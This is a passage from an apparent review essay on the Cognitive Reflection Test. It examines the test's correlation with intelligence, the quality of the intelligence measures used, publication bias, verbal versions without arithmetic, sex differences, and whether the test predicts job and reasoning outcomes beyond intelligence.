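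|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | One brief test | One | 3 to 9 minutes | .49 or less |
| Fair | One or two | One or two | 10 to 19 minutes | .50 to .71 |
| Good | Two to eight | Two or three | 20 to 39 minutes | .72 to .94 |
| Excellent | Nine or more | Three or more | 40 minutes or more | .95 or more |

Gignac and Bates used the grades in a meta-analysis of brain volume and intelligence. The corrected correlation rose by .08 with each step up in grade, and a later meta-analysis of intelligence and memory for faces found the same increase. Callis and colleagues expected a similar pattern for financial literacy.

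An intelligence test's correlation with the CRT should depend on how well the test measures *g*. Suppose the CRT correlates .70 with *g*, as it reportedly did in the twin data, and shares nothing else with the intelligence test. A test that correlates .95 with *g* should then correlate .70 × .95 = .67 with the CRT, while one that correlates only .60 with *g* should correlate .42. Correcting for random error doesn't close this gap, because even a perfectly reliable vocabulary test would still measure only vocabulary.

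The 12-minute Wonderlic would be a "fair" test by testing time. The 16-item test used by Glöckner and Jekel, and by Tolomeo and colleagues, is probably "good", because it takes up to 20 minutes and has four kinds of question. Tolomeo and colleagues also estimate that a general factor accounts for 59 percent of the variance in its total scores (a correlation of about .77 with that factor). If the figure of .08 per grade also applies to the CRT, the difference in grade would explain less than half of the gap between .43 and .62. The pooled .53 would also be too low. If most of the studies behind it used "fair" tests, "excellent" ones might give a correlation of about .69.

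Admission scores are harder to judge as measures of intelligence. The SAT is a long test, which should make it a good measure, but self-reported scores and selective admissions may have lowered Frederick's correlation of .44 between SAT and CRT scores.

Tests can also correlate strongly with the CRT for reasons other than *g*. Tolomeo and colleagues suspect that the CRT and their intelligence test share a more specific skill, partly because the CRT correlated so strongly with verbal reasoning. In addition, when they modeled the CRT and the four kinds of question under a single general factor, the verbal reasoning factor had a negative residual variance, which is impossible. The CRT's high correlation with this intelligence test may therefore overstate its correlation with general intelligence.

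Callis and colleagues, a little oddly, counted the CRT as an intelligence test, so their analysis could include any study that compared it with financial literacy. This assumes that the CRT measures intelligence, which the other meta-analysis was designed to test. They also name the three-item version as an example of a poor measure.

### Who takes the tests

Three-quarters of the participants in the Italian study were undergraduates, but the sample doesn't seem to have had the narrow range of ability that lowers correlations in many student samples. The standard deviation of the participants' intelligence scores was 3.61, compared with 3.75 for the 96,958 people who took the original English version, and the average scores were almost identical. Correcting for the slightly narrower range would raise the correlation only from .62 to .63. Correlations averaged .40 among the students in Santiago,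 who may have been a more select group.

The setting may matter more than the type of person. Tolomeo and colleagues told their unsupervised online participants to finish the intelligence test within 20 minutes and without aids, but they couldn't enforce either rule. They also didn't record how long people took or whether anyone took part twice. Glöckner and Jekel's participants also took both tests online, when they signed up for the university's pool of volunteers. Shared errors from carelessness or cheating could therefore explain part of the high correlations in these two studies, though nobody has measured how much.

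Previous exposure to the puzzles could lower the correlation considerably. If a fifth of Frederick's respondents had already known all three answers, whatever their intelligence, they would all have scored 3, and the correlation with the Wonderlic would have fallen from .43 to about .31. The drop would be smaller if intelligent people were more likely to know the puzzles, which is plausible, since students and regular participants in psychology studies come across them most often. But familiarity does not explain the gap between Frederick's .43 and the recent studies well. He collected his data before he published the test, when few people could have known it, and the recent studies came after it had become famous.

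Hard items also limit the correlation. Suppose that everyone above a certain ability level solves a puzzle and nobody below it does. If half of all people solve it, and ability follows a bell curve, the correlation between solving the puzzle and ability is .80. If only 14 percent solve it, as with the hardest puzzle in the joint experiment by Meyer and colleagues, the correlation is .64, because the other 86 percent all get the same score. For the three-item test, with scores spread as they were in Frederick's sample, the same reasoning gives a maximum of about .92. The maximum would be lower in a group where most people score zero. Tolomeo and colleagues chose a six-item version partly because it should work better for people of lower ability.

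This effect is small in Frederick's own data, where correcting for it would raise the correlation from .43 to about .47. Correcting for a narrow range of ability might add another .08. These adjustments and the lower quality of the Wonderlic could explain most of the gap between the early and recent correlations, but each rests on assumptions that are hard to check. Researchers could settle the matter by giving the same people the three-item test, a longer one and a broad set of intelligence tests under supervision.

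### Decisions about what to count

The team's preference for the three-item score probably made little difference. The tables for job performance and training contain eight comparisons of a three-item score with a longer test in the same people. The longer test had the higher correlation in six, but the gaps were mostly .05 or less, and for training the two kinds of test had almost the same average correlation. If the team also preferred the three-item score for intelligence, the uncorrected average correlation with intelligence is slightly lower than the longer tests would have given, and the correction for reliability should make up most of the difference.

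Counting the same people twice is harder to rule out. Otero's doctoral thesis supplied 475 people for the job performance analysis and 898 for the training analysis, and Salgado and colleagues published results from 705 students at the same university in the same year. If some students are in both, an analysis that includes both would count them twice. The sex differences analysis included two earlier meta-analyses, of 13 and 5 samples, because the team couldn't get all the original studies. The team represented each meta-analysis by a set of artificial results with the same average and spread. Any sample the team had also found separately would appear twice. Repeated samples make the confidence interval too narrow, though they don't push the average in a particular direction.

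Many intelligence tests include word problems with numbers, and so does the CRT. Callis and colleagues give an example from a well-known test battery, which asks how many packs of six muffins a family of four needs each morning if each person eats three. They count this as a numeracy question, although test specialists classify it mainly as fluid reasoning. If the intelligence score includes questions like this, some of its correlation with the CRT comes from the word problems that both contain. To deal with this problem, Callis and colleagues estimated the correlation between financial literacy and general ability both with and without the tests of quantitative skill. The same comparison for the CRT would show how much of the .53 correlation depends on arithmetic.

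The corrected correlation of .53 also depends on a small number of reliability estimates. According to Callis and colleagues, the 2022 meta-analysis found an average reliability of .61 for the three-item test, from 12 estimates. If the later average of .68, from 46 estimates, is more accurate, the corrected correlation should be about .50. If the 2022 meta-analysis did use .61 in its correction, the average uncorrected correlation was probably nearer .39 than the .41 that a reliability of .68 implies.

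### What a newer search would add

The intelligence paper leaves out Welsh's study, the joint experiment by Meyer and colleagues, and both 2026 studies because its search apparently ended around the start of 2020.

Adding the newer results wouldn't change the average weighted by sample size much. Welsh, Glöckner and Jekel, and Tolomeo and colleagues tested 1,036 people in total. If the intelligence analysis has 20,307 people, the largest number in any of the six analyses, adding the new samples would raise the average uncorrected correlation by about .01. If it has only 5,000, the increase would be about .04. The credibility interval would probably change more, because all three new correlations are well above the old average.

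### Publication bias

Researchers are more likely to write up statistically significant results, and journals are more likely to accept them. If weak correlations stay unpublished, a meta-analysis of the published ones overestimates the average. The team looked for unpublished work, but neither of its companion papers reports a statistical test for publication bias, and the abstract of the intelligence paper doesn't mention one.

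*Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis by Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), pooled correlations from 145 samples between belief in conspiracy theories and scores on the CRT or on questionnaires about thinking style. The average correlation was −.19 (confidence interval −.21 to −.17), so more reflective people were slightly less likely to believe in conspiracies.

Yelbuz and colleagues began with a *funnel plot*, which shows each study's correlation against its precision. Large studies should cluster around the average, and small ones should scatter widely on both sides of it. If small studies with weak results are missing, one side of the funnel is partly empty. The funnel was significantly lopsided on a regression test (p = .038) but not on a rank correlation test (p = .155). However, the small studies tended to have weaker correlations than the large ones,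 which is the opposite of what publication bias would produce.

Yelbuz and colleagues also used a *p-curve*, which uses only the significant results. If there is no real effect, significant p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and .05. If there is a real effect, most of them are close to 0, which is what they found. This shows that the correlation isn't zero. They also take it as evidence against publication bias, but studies with weak results could still be missing, because the p-curve leaves out nonsignificant results.

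Their comparison of published and unpublished work is more convincing. They searched preprint servers and emailed the researchers in the field, about 45 percent of whom replied, and ended up with 23 unpublished studies and 122 published ones. The average correlations in the two groups differed by only about .02, which could easily be due to chance.

Yelbuz and colleagues were also more open about their choices than the CRT team. They registered their plan before collecting the data and included only one study from each data set. When a study reported several correlations of the same kind, they used the weakest in the main analysis and the strongest in a second one. Running both analyses for the CRT and intelligence would show how much the .53 depends on which correlation the CRT team picked from each sample.

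Publication bias is probably a smaller problem for intelligence than for conspiracy beliefs. With a true correlation of about .4, even a study of 50 people will usually get a significant result, so researchers would rarely have a nonsignificant one to withhold. A funnel plot would also be hard to interpret because the studies differ so much. If small laboratory studies used good intelligence tests and large online surveys used short quizzes, the small studies would have higher correlations even without publication bias.

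## Reflection tests without arithmetic

The Santiago team also pooled a few verbal reflection tests. In a typical question, you are running a race, you overtake the runner in second place, and you have to say what place you are in now. Many people think of first place, but the leader is still ahead, so you are second.

Verbal reflection tests keep the CRT's tempting wrong answers but remove the arithmetic. If the CRT correlates with intelligence because of its arithmetic, verbal tests should correlate with intelligence less. If the correlation comes from general reasoning, most of it should remain, because noticing that the first answer is wrong also takes reasoning. Comparing the two kinds of test can also show whether they share anything besides ability, as they should if some people check their first answers more readily than others.

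### Trick questions in place of sums

Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, found four reflection questions without arithmetic by searching for brain teasers online. They wanted new questions partly because many people already knew the old ones. Among experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 94 percent had seen at least one of Frederick's puzzles, while 29 percent had seen at least one of the new questions.

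| Question | Lure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| You overtake the runner in second place. What place are you in? | First | Second |
| A farmer has 15 sheep, and all but 8 die. How many are left? | 7 | 8 |
| Emily's father has three daughters, and the first two are April and May. Who is the third? | June | Emily |
| How much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, three feet wide and three feet long? | 27 cubic feet | None |

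Two of the four still look like maths problems. In *Measuring cognitive reflection without maths*, Sirota, Dewberry and colleagues (2021) worried that the sheep question could unsettle people who are anxious about maths, even though it needs no calculation. They collected 46 trick questions, dropped 20 and tested the rest on 455 people in Britain and the United States. They then chose ten, favouring questions of medium difficulty that few people knew and that drew many intuitive wrong answers. One describes a one-storey house where everything is pink and asks what colour the stairs are. Another asks which way the smoke blows from an electric train.

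Sirota and colleagues also asked four psychologists who study intuitive and analytic thinking to rate how suitable each question was. The psychologists agreed no more than expected by chance, so Sirota and colleagues sensibly gave the ratings little weight. Still, it's a little awkward that specialists couldn't agree on which questions test reflection.

### How much of the overlap remains

Three studies each gave all their participants a verbal test, an ordinary CRT, a numeracy test and some measure of intelligence. The correlations in the table are uncorrected.

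| Study | People | Verbal and ordinary test with each other | Numeracy: verbal test | Numeracy: ordinary test | Intelligence: verbal test | Intelligence: ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Oppenheimer | 143 | .51 | .31 | .58 | .38 (SAT) | .59 (SAT) |
| Sirota and colleagues | 270 | .41 | .36 | .51 | .34 (vocabulary), .30 (matrices) | .32 (vocabulary), .40 (matrices) |
| Sobkow and colleagues | 583 | .48 | .38 | .63 | .28 (matrices) | .48 (matrices) |

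Removing the arithmetic weakened the link with numeracy in all three studies, but the effect on the link with intelligence is less clear. Sirota and colleagues found that the verbal test correlated with vocabulary as strongly as the ordinary CRT did, and the difference between the two tests' correlations with matrix puzzles could be due to chance. Assuming vocabulary and matrix scores correlate .40 with each other, their average would correlate about .38 with the verbal test and .43 with the ordinary one. If so, arithmetic accounts for very little of the ordinary test's overlap with intelligence.

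Their participants were an unusual group, though. Most were students at the University of Essex, and the group averaged 29.5 out of 35 on the matrix puzzles, which left little room to distinguish the highest scorers. More than half had learned English as a foreign language, and differences in English proficiency could have raised the correlation between the verbal test and vocabulary.

The drop was much larger in Poland, where Sobkow and colleagues tested a broad sample of adults. After allowing for measurement error, the ordinary CRT correlated .76 with fluid intelligence and the verbal test .45, so the shared variance fell from 57 to 20 percent. The four matrix puzzles were a poor measure of intelligence, but the same puzzles were used for both tests. Thomson and Oppenheimer's SAT figures also fell sharply, partly because a third of an SAT score at the time came from maths.

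Correcting Thomson and Oppenheimer's results for measurement error gives three correlations that can't all be true: .91 between the two reflection tests, .86 between the ordinary CRT and numeracy, and .51 between the verbal test and numeracy. The first two imply that the third is at least .56. The likely cause is the reliability of .51 that they used for the verbal test's four questions. Those questions, on topics such as sheep and daughters, have little in common except that they are trick questions, so that reliability is too low and the .91 is probably too high.

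### What the two kinds of test share

Sobkow and colleagues compared five models, which show how clearly verbal reflection stood apart from the other tests. The misfit in the table measures how far the answers differ from each model's predictions. A correct model would have a misfit of about 205.

| Model | Misfit | Error of approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate factors | 157 | .000 |
| Ordinary CRT and numeracy share a factor | 162 | .000 |
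| Verbal test and numeracy share a factor | 433 | .043 |
| Verbal test and ordinary CRT share a factor | 527 | .052 |
| One factor for everything | 583 | .055 |

They chose the second model, which treats verbal reflection as a separate factor, because it is simpler than the first. They had included the third model only as a control and expected it to do worse than the model that combines the two reflection tests, but it did better. This may be partly because the numeracy test has only four questions, so putting them in the wrong group affects fewer correlations.

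Based on the factor correlations that Sobkow and colleagues report for the first model, numeracy and fluid intelligence together account for about 89 percent of the differences in the ordinary CRT, but only about 32 percent in the verbal test. If the two tests had only these abilities in common, they would correlate .54. They correlate .62, so they share very little else.

The verbal factor is hard to interpret because about two-thirds of it is unrelated to the two abilities, yet hardly any of that part shows up in the ordinary CRT. Either that part is reflection and the ordinary CRT measures very little of it, or the ordinary CRT does measure reflection and most of the verbal factor is something else, perhaps vocabulary or skill at spotting trick questions. The joint experiment by Meyer and colleagues found a much larger surplus overlap between the CRT and questions without maths, but it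 had no intelligence test and relied on large corrections for measurement error.

*A reflection on cognitive reflection* (Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić, 2020) reports a study of 506 students in Croatia who took a ten-item CRT and the same four-question numeracy test that Sobkow and colleagues used. One numeracy question asks how often a five-sided die will land on an odd number in 50 throws (the answer is 30). The numeracy test has no lures, yet it correlated .93 with the CRT after allowing for measurement error. A model with one factor for both tests fitted as well as a model with two, so the tests were practically indistinguishable.

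Erceg and colleagues also checked whether CRT puzzles with more tempting lures were better measures of the shared factor. The correlation was −.08, which they took as more evidence that lures don't matter. But they had only ten puzzles, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.7 to .6.

The students also took a verbal reflection test, and the results appear in a preprint with the same main title, *A reflection on cognitive reflection*. The verbal test's correlations with intelligence and numerical ability were substantially lower than the ordinary CRT's, so those abilities didn't explain everything it measured. To see whether the rest was reflection, Erceg and colleagues checked whether scores were related to belief bias and actively open-minded thinking. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, all flowers have petals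 and roses have petals, but it doesn't follow that roses are flowers. The questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking asks people whether they think it's right to consider evidence against their own beliefs. Once the researchers controlled for intelligence and numerical ability, verbal test scores were no longer related to either measure.

This is a serious problem for the reflection view, because someone who stops to question "first place" should also stop to question the argument about roses. Thomson and Oppenheimer's data are more favourable. Their four questions correlated .42 with performance on belief bias problems, and their published correlations imply that about .27 would remain after controlling for numeracy and SAT scores. A short numeracy quiz and self-reported SAT scores probably don't fully control for intelligence, so it may still explain part of the .27. On the other hand,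 the four questions have low reliability, which tends to lower the correlation.

In the published paper, Erceg and colleagues suggest that the CRT and the numeracy test both reward people who are careful from the start, whether or not a question has a lure. If they are right, controlling for numerical ability also removes some carefulness, which could explain why the verbal test was then no longer related to belief bias. Their results would then count against the idea that lures measure something special, but not against the importance of a general habit of thinking carefully.

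### Why the pooled analysis found no difference

Otero Moral and colleagues found that verbal and ordinary reflection tests behaved alike. In a 2024 paper, the team also reported that the different kinds of test correlate substantially, and interpreted this as a sign that they measure the same thing. In the Polish data, by contrast, ability accounts for nearly all of the variance in one test and a third of the variance in the other.

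Sobkow and colleagues put both kinds of test in one model, while the pooled analysis seems to have included only one reflection score at a time.

The choice of verbal tests probably matters as well. Otero and colleagues count a test as verbal if it needs no mathematical operations, even if its questions mention numbers, so Thomson and Oppenheimer's test qualifies. The ten-question test by Sirota and colleagues came out only in late 2020, after Otero and colleagues had apparently finished their search, so short tests like Thomson and Oppenheimer's may have supplied much of the verbal data. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlations of such short tests a lot, which can make a verbal test look almost identical to the ordinary CRT, as with the corrected correlation of .91. The corrected correlation is .62 in the Polish data and about .54 in the Essex data, calculated from the reliabilities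 that Sirota and colleagues report.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. The worst of the five Polish models, which has a single factor, has an error of approximation of .055, and many researchers accept anything below .06. Someone who tried only that model could reasonably have reported that a single general ability explains all four tests. The model looks poor only next to those that give verbal reflection its own factor. Otero Moral and colleagues had few verbal studies, so they could easily have missed such a factor. The Polish result comes from one online sample, though, and needs repeating.

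### What people say as they answer

Correlations can't show whether someone who answers "second place" stopped to think. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) recorded people talking through the ten verbal questions. Across two studies, 149 people thought aloud, 47 on a university campus in the American South and 102 online. A control group of 52 on the campus answered without thinking aloud and scored about the same, so talking doesn't seem to have changed how people did.

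Raters listened for signs of reflection, such as a person reconsidering a first answer or giving a reason for or against one. They counted "1st obviously. No actually … 2nd" as reflective, but not a plain "2nd". By this standard, 80 percent of the correct answers on campus and 69 percent of those online involved reflection. Among answers that matched the lure, such as "first", the figures were 29 percent on campus and 24 percent online.

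A correct answer on the verbal test is therefore a fairly good sign of reflection, and probably a better sign than a correct answer on the ordinary CRT. Byrd and colleagues cite an earlier think-aloud study of the arithmetic puzzles in which 77 percent of correct responses began with the right answer. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a person can begin with the right answer and then check it.

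The ratings are rough. A person who has second thoughts without voicing them counts as unreflective. In the campus study, the raters agreed only moderately, and in the online study the principal investigator did all the rating.

In 27 percent of the campus recordings and 17 percent of the online ones, people mentioned having seen at least one of the verbal questions before. They scored about one standard deviation higher than the others. The verbal questions may be losing their main practical advantage, which is that they are less familiar than the arithmetic puzzles. In the Polish sample, between 24 and 40 percent of people said they knew each verbal question, compared with 21 to 30 percent for each arithmetic puzzle.

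After each question, Byrd and colleagues asked people whether the lure had occurred to them. Those who answered correctly mostly said it hadn't. On Frederick's account, the solver thinks of the lure first and then rejects it, but many of these people seem to have reached the right answer by thinking about the question without being tempted. That kind of thinking is harder to tell apart from ordinary reasoning ability, and the study didn't include an intelligence test that could separate the two.

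### What the numbers do to men's and women's scores

The gap between men's and women's scores also helps show how much the CRT's arithmetic matters. Frederick thought that men scored higher on the CRT because they were more likely to reflect. If so, they should also score higher on verbal reflection tests.

Men score higher than women on verbal reflection tests, but only slightly. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Otero and colleagues pooled 112 samples with 66,109 people and found that men scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than women on numerical tests. On verbal tests, with 25 samples and 9,916 people, the difference was 0.10. After correction for measurement error, the gaps were 0.47 and 0.13. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.39 means that about 65 of every 100 men score above the average woman, and a gap of 0.10 means that about 54 do.

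Many of the people who took the verbal tests did not take the numerical ones, so differences between the samples could explain some of this. But the gap between men and women is also smaller on the verbal test when the same people take both. In the Polish study, it was 0.52 on the ordinary CRT and 0.09 on the verbal test. In Thomson and Oppenheimer's study, male students got 66 percent of Frederick's puzzles right and female students 36 percent, compared with 61 and 53 percent on the new questions.

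So most of the gap between men and women comes from the arithmetic, and Frederick's explanation looks doubtful. This doesn't help much in deciding whether the verbal tests measure reflection or intelligence, because women in Frederick's sample scored slightly higher than men on the Wonderlic. A verbal test that measured only general intelligence would therefore also show little or no gap.

The numbers may affect scores through confidence as well as skill. People in the Polish sample who were more anxious about maths did worse on both tests, and the correlation was stronger for the ordinary CRT (−.38) than for the verbal test (−.24). Otero and colleagues suggest comparing women who are anxious about maths with women who aren't, to see whether anxiety lowers their scores.

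## What the test predicts once intelligence is known

If the CRT measures something besides intelligence, it should improve predictions of people's decisions, grades or work even when researchers already know how intelligent each person is. Psychologists call this improvement *incremental validity*. A blog post from PLOS, a publisher of scientific journals, illustrates it with ice cream sales and drownings. Both rise on hot days, so ice cream sales predict drownings, but they don't improve the prediction once the temperature is known. On the view that the CRT measures only intelligence, its scores likewise shouldn't improve predictions once intelligence is known.

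To test whether the CRT improves predictions made from intelligence scores, researchers predict an outcome from intelligence scores alone, and then from intelligence and CRT scores together. They compare either how much variance each prediction explains or its *multiple correlation*, which is the correlation between the best prediction from the scores used and the actual outcome.

### Why a weak intelligence test makes the CRT look useful

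Controlling for intelligence only works if the intelligence test is accurate. The CRT can improve on a weak intelligence test simply by being another weak intelligence test, just as ice cream sales tell you something more about how hot it is if your thermometer is faulty. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, used simulations to demonstrate that the usual regression methods very often show incremental validity where there is none.

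Suppose that intelligence correlates .50 with the quality of people's decisions and .60 with the CRT, and that the CRT has no other connection with decision quality. The CRT will then correlate .60 × .50 = .30 with decision quality. The table shows the results a regression would give with intelligence tests of different quality.

| Correlation between the intelligence test and actual intelligence | Variance in decisions explained by the intelligence test | Variance added by the CRT |
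|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% | 0 |
| .80 | 16% | 1.5 points |
| .60 | 9% | 4.2 points |

In a study of 350 people, both of these gains would be statistically significant, although the CRT predicts decisions only through intelligence.

### Reasoning problems

In 2011 the psychologists Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich reported a much larger gain. They gave 346 university students Frederick's three puzzles and 20 other problems in a two-hour session. Fifteen of the problems tested for well-known biases, such as sticking with a bad choice because you have already paid for it. The other five were logic problems like the one about roses and petals. Fifty-six percent of the students got none of the CRT puzzles right, and 7 percent got all three.

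The researchers measured intelligence with a vocabulary test and a matrix test. They also measured executive functioning, the mental control people use to switch between tasks, hold information in mind and suppress automatic responses. In one test of executive functioning, students heard a series of digits and had to add each one to the digit before it. Questionnaires measured thinking dispositions, including open-mindedness, superstition and concern for the future.

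| Measures, in the order they entered the regression | Variance added |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and matrices | 17.3 points |
| Executive functioning | 5.6 points |
| Thinking dispositions | 2.1 points |
| CRT | 11.2 points |

The researchers entered the CRT last, so any predictive power it shared with the other measures was attributed to them. It still added more than executive functioning and dispositions combined. When the researchers moved the digit task, a test of working memory, into the intelligence group, the CRT added 10.8 points.

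Toplak and her colleagues think this is because intelligence tests measure what people can do when they try their hardest, while the CRT measures how much thinking they typically do when an easy answer is available. They describe people as "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort when they can.

A weak intelligence measure could also produce a gain, and the published correlations allow a rough check. If the CRT were related to the reasoning problems only through intelligence, their correlation would be

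(intelligence test with CRT × intelligence test with problems) ÷ (intelligence test with actual intelligence)²

The vocabulary, matrix and digit tests together correlated .40 with the CRT and .47 with the reasoning problems. If these tests measured intelligence perfectly, and intelligence fully explained the correlation between the CRT and the problems, that correlation would be .19. By the grading scheme that Callis and colleagues used, three tests of different abilities make a "good" measure, which correlates between .72 and .94 with general intelligence. Even at .72, the expected correlation between the CRT and the problems is only .36. The actual correlation was .49, so intelligence is very unlikely to explain all of it.

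Numeracy could explain some of the rest. Several of the problems were about probability or sample size, and the study had no numeracy test. Sinayev and Peters, who measured numeracy, found that the CRT added very little, but all their predictors together explained far less of the variance than the 36 percent here. Arithmetic is probably not the whole explanation, since Meyer and colleagues found that the CRT improved on a maths test for three of their four outcomes. The reasoning problems also have tempting wrong answers, as the CRT does, so people who are good at spotting trick questions would do well on both.

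### Jobs and training

Employers already have intelligence tests, so they need to know whether adding the CRT would help them choose better people. Otero and colleagues tried to answer this with their corrected correlations between the CRT and job performance (.36) and success in training (.37).

Most of the studies they pooled didn't include an intelligence test, so the team filled in the missing correlations from other sources. It used its own estimate of .53 for the CRT and intelligence, and took the correlations of intelligence with job performance (.44) and training (.62) from a separate meta-analysis by Salgado and Moscoso.

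| Outcome | Multiple correlation, intelligence only | Multiple correlation, intelligence and CRT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .440 | .465 | .025 |
| Training | .620 | .622 | .002 |

If the CRT predicted job performance only through intelligence, its correlation with job performance would be .44 × .53 = .23. The pooled correlation is .36, so the CRT can add some predictive value beyond intelligence. For training, the expected correlation is .33 and the pooled correlation is .37, so the CRT can add almost none.

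Even the gain for job performance is small. If an employer hires the top fifth of applicants on an intelligence test, the new employees will perform about .62 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Adding the CRT raises that to .65. Real tests contain measurement error, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

Otero and colleagues conclude that reflection and intelligence are related but different, because both help predict job performance. They also report that the CRT's contribution was statistically significant for both job performance and training. Significance means little here, because they set the sample size at 4,427, an average across the meta-analyses they combined. With a sample that large, even the gain of .002 for training is significant.

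The gain for job performance also depends heavily on the .53 correlation. The table shows how the gain changes as this correlation varies and the other two stay at .44 and .36.

| Correlation between the CRT and intelligence | Why it might be the right figure | Multiple correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| .53 | Pooled estimate | .465 | .025 |
| .56 | Average of four student samples in Santiago | .461 | .021 |
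| .62 | Recent studies with longer tests, uncorrected | .454 | .014 |
| .70 | Rough guess for the best intelligence tests | .446 | .006 |
| .80 | Close to the corrected figure from the Italian study | .440 | 0 |

The gain in predicting job performance falls by almost half if the test's correlation with intelligence is .62, and disappears if it is .80. The gain for training disappears at a correlation of about .60. If the pooled correlation of .53 is too low, as the recent studies suggest, the true gain for job performance is below .025.

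The .36 may also be slightly too high. Pairing each correlation in the team's data with the right reliability gives .32 to .34, and the gain is then between .012 and .018, even with the pooled .53.

The correlation between intelligence and job performance is less settled, and a lower value would mean that the CRT adds more to the prediction of performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a correlation of .22 in data from this century, compared with earlier estimates of .31 and .51. Personnel psychologists still disagree about the size of the correlation, partly because they disagree about when to correct for restriction of range.

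If intelligence correlates .31 with performance, adding the CRT would raise the multiple correlation by about .08. If the figure is .22, the CRT would be the better predictor, and intelligence would add almost nothing to it. That's hard to believe of a test so closely related to intelligence. More likely, the two sets of studies measured different kinds of performance. Several of the CRT studies used laboratory tasks or work samples, which may be easier to predict than a manager's opinion of someone's work.

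### Studies of students, managers and employees

Giving the same people both tests is more informative. For a doctoral thesis, Otero gave 475 people both tests and a work sample, and the CRT explained about 1 percent of the variance in performance beyond what intelligence explained.

*Cognitive Reflection and General Mental Ability as Predictors of Job Performance* measures job performance with an assessment centre, a set of exercises that employers use to see how applicants might behave at work. Only 100 of the 705 Santiago students went through it. Four judges rated them as they worked through a tray of office tasks, gave a speech and took part in two group discussions. The ratings correlated .32 with the CRT and .36 with the Wonderlic.

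After correcting these figures, Salgado and colleagues found that the CRT raised the multiple correlation by .025, the same gain as in the later meta-analysis. The two results aren't independent, because the meta-analysis includes these students. With only 100 people, the CRT's contribution also wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). The published coefficients match a correlation of .56 between the two tests, which is the average for all four samples, but the corrected correlation among these 100 students was .65. Using .65 reduces the gain to .014.

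The other three samples, with 605 students, had academic outcomes: average grades, university entry scores and a marketing exam. Adding the CRT raised the multiple correlation from .360 to .372.

The 13-item CRT that all these students took is also unusual because it offers only two answers to each puzzle, the lure and the right one. Someone who guesses will get about half right. Seeing 5 cents next to 10 cents hints that the obvious answer might be wrong, so the test is probably a weaker measure of whether people check their answers without prompting.

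In *Cognitive Reflection, Life Satisfaction, Emotional Balance and Job Performance*, Lado, Otero and Salgado (2021) gave the same 13 puzzles to 245 managers in Spanish companies, recruited through LinkedIn. CRT scores correlated .04 with job performance. The managers reported their own performance by recalling where their last appraisal placed them among their colleagues. They may have remembered their appraisals as better than they were, and the researchers had no way to check.

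Lado and colleagues suggest that whatever the CRT measures apart from intelligence doesn't matter for job performance, but they didn't measure intelligence, so the study can't show this. Their result fits the view that the CRT predicts performance only through intelligence, if intelligence itself predicts performance only weakly. If intelligence and performance correlate at .22, the CRT would then have an observed correlation of about .10 with performance. This is within the margin of error around the study's correlation of .04, which runs from about −.09 to .16.

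Supervisors' ratings are the usual measure of performance in this field, but Otero and colleagues noted that the studies they pooled lacked them. *Predicting Job Performance* (Earll, 2026), a master's thesis at Illinois State University, used such ratings. Cognitive reflection explained a significant part of the variance in performance that general ability and conscientiousness didn't explain. This held across industries and ages and for both sexes. The relationship between ability and performance also changed with people's level of reflection, which fits Pennycook and Ross's argument that good thinking takes both ability and the willingness to use it.

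Earll treats reflection as "a distinct construct" on this basis. But a statistically significant gain in prediction is weak support for that conclusion, because the gain can be very small and can come from an ability test that measures intelligence poorly. Still, the thesis is the best reason so far to repeat the work with supervisors' ratings and a long intelligence test.

### Decisions without lures, and geometry

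In the study by Glöckner and Jekel, the decisions had no tempting wrong answers. The 249 participants each made 250 choices between two stocks. For each choice, they saw what four experts predicted about each stock and how often each expert was right, such as 78 times out of 100. The researchers counted a choice as rational if it was the better option according to probability theory, and paid participants 4 cents for each rational choice.

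People with higher CRT scores made more rational choices (r = .32). After the researchers controlled for intelligence, age and sex, the CRT's coefficient was .14 (p = .063), and the coefficient for intelligence was .28. Judging from these figures, the CRT explained only about 1 percent of the variance beyond the other predictors, compared with about 5 percent for intelligence.

The response times don't fit the reflection view well. People who took longer over their choices did better (r = .40), but people with high CRT scores didn't take longer, and they were faster once the researchers controlled for intelligence. If the CRT measures a habit of stopping to think, high scorers should take longer, at least in tasks where extra time helps. Glöckner and Jekel suggest that more reflective people go through the same mental process more efficiently and consistently, which sounds a lot like ability.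 The study didn't measure numeracy, which could also make people faster and more accurate.

In *Predicting students' performance on geometric problem-solving tasks*, Rubio-Sánchez, Gómez-Veiga and Gómez-Chacón (2026) tested 303 pupils in years 8 to 11 at a school near Madrid. The pupils took a five-item CRT, Raven's matrices and 11 geometry problems. In one problem, they saw a hat drawn on a grid and had to draw a shape with a longer perimeter but a smaller area. Many pupils assume this is impossible because they think a longer perimeter always means a larger area.

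Rubio-Sánchez and colleagues found that school year and matrix scores together explained 16 percent of the variance in geometry scores, and that adding the CRT raised this to 19 percent. The CRT still contributed after they added maths grades, which suggests that it wasn't only measuring how good pupils were at school maths.

However, the CRT correlated only .23 with the matrices, far below the .62 that Glöckner and Jekel found with a broader intelligence test, possibly in part because the CRT was very hard for these pupils, who averaged 0.75 out of 5. The low correlation left more for the CRT to add. If it had been .62 and nothing else had changed, the CRT would have explained less than 1 percent of additional variance.

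### How good the intelligence tests were

The formula from the student study by Toplak and her colleagues also works in reverse. It gives the break-even point, which is how closely the intelligence test would have to correlate with actual intelligence for intelligence to fully explain the observed link between the CRT and the outcome. If the test correlates more closely than that, the CRT must predict the outcome for some other reason too; otherwise, intelligence could explain the whole link.

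| Study | Outcome | Intelligence measure | Break-even point | Likely correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toplak and colleagues | Reasoning problems | Vocabulary, matrices and working memory | .62 | .72 to .94 |
| Glöckner and Jekel | Choices between stocks | 16 questions of four kinds | .84 | About .77 |
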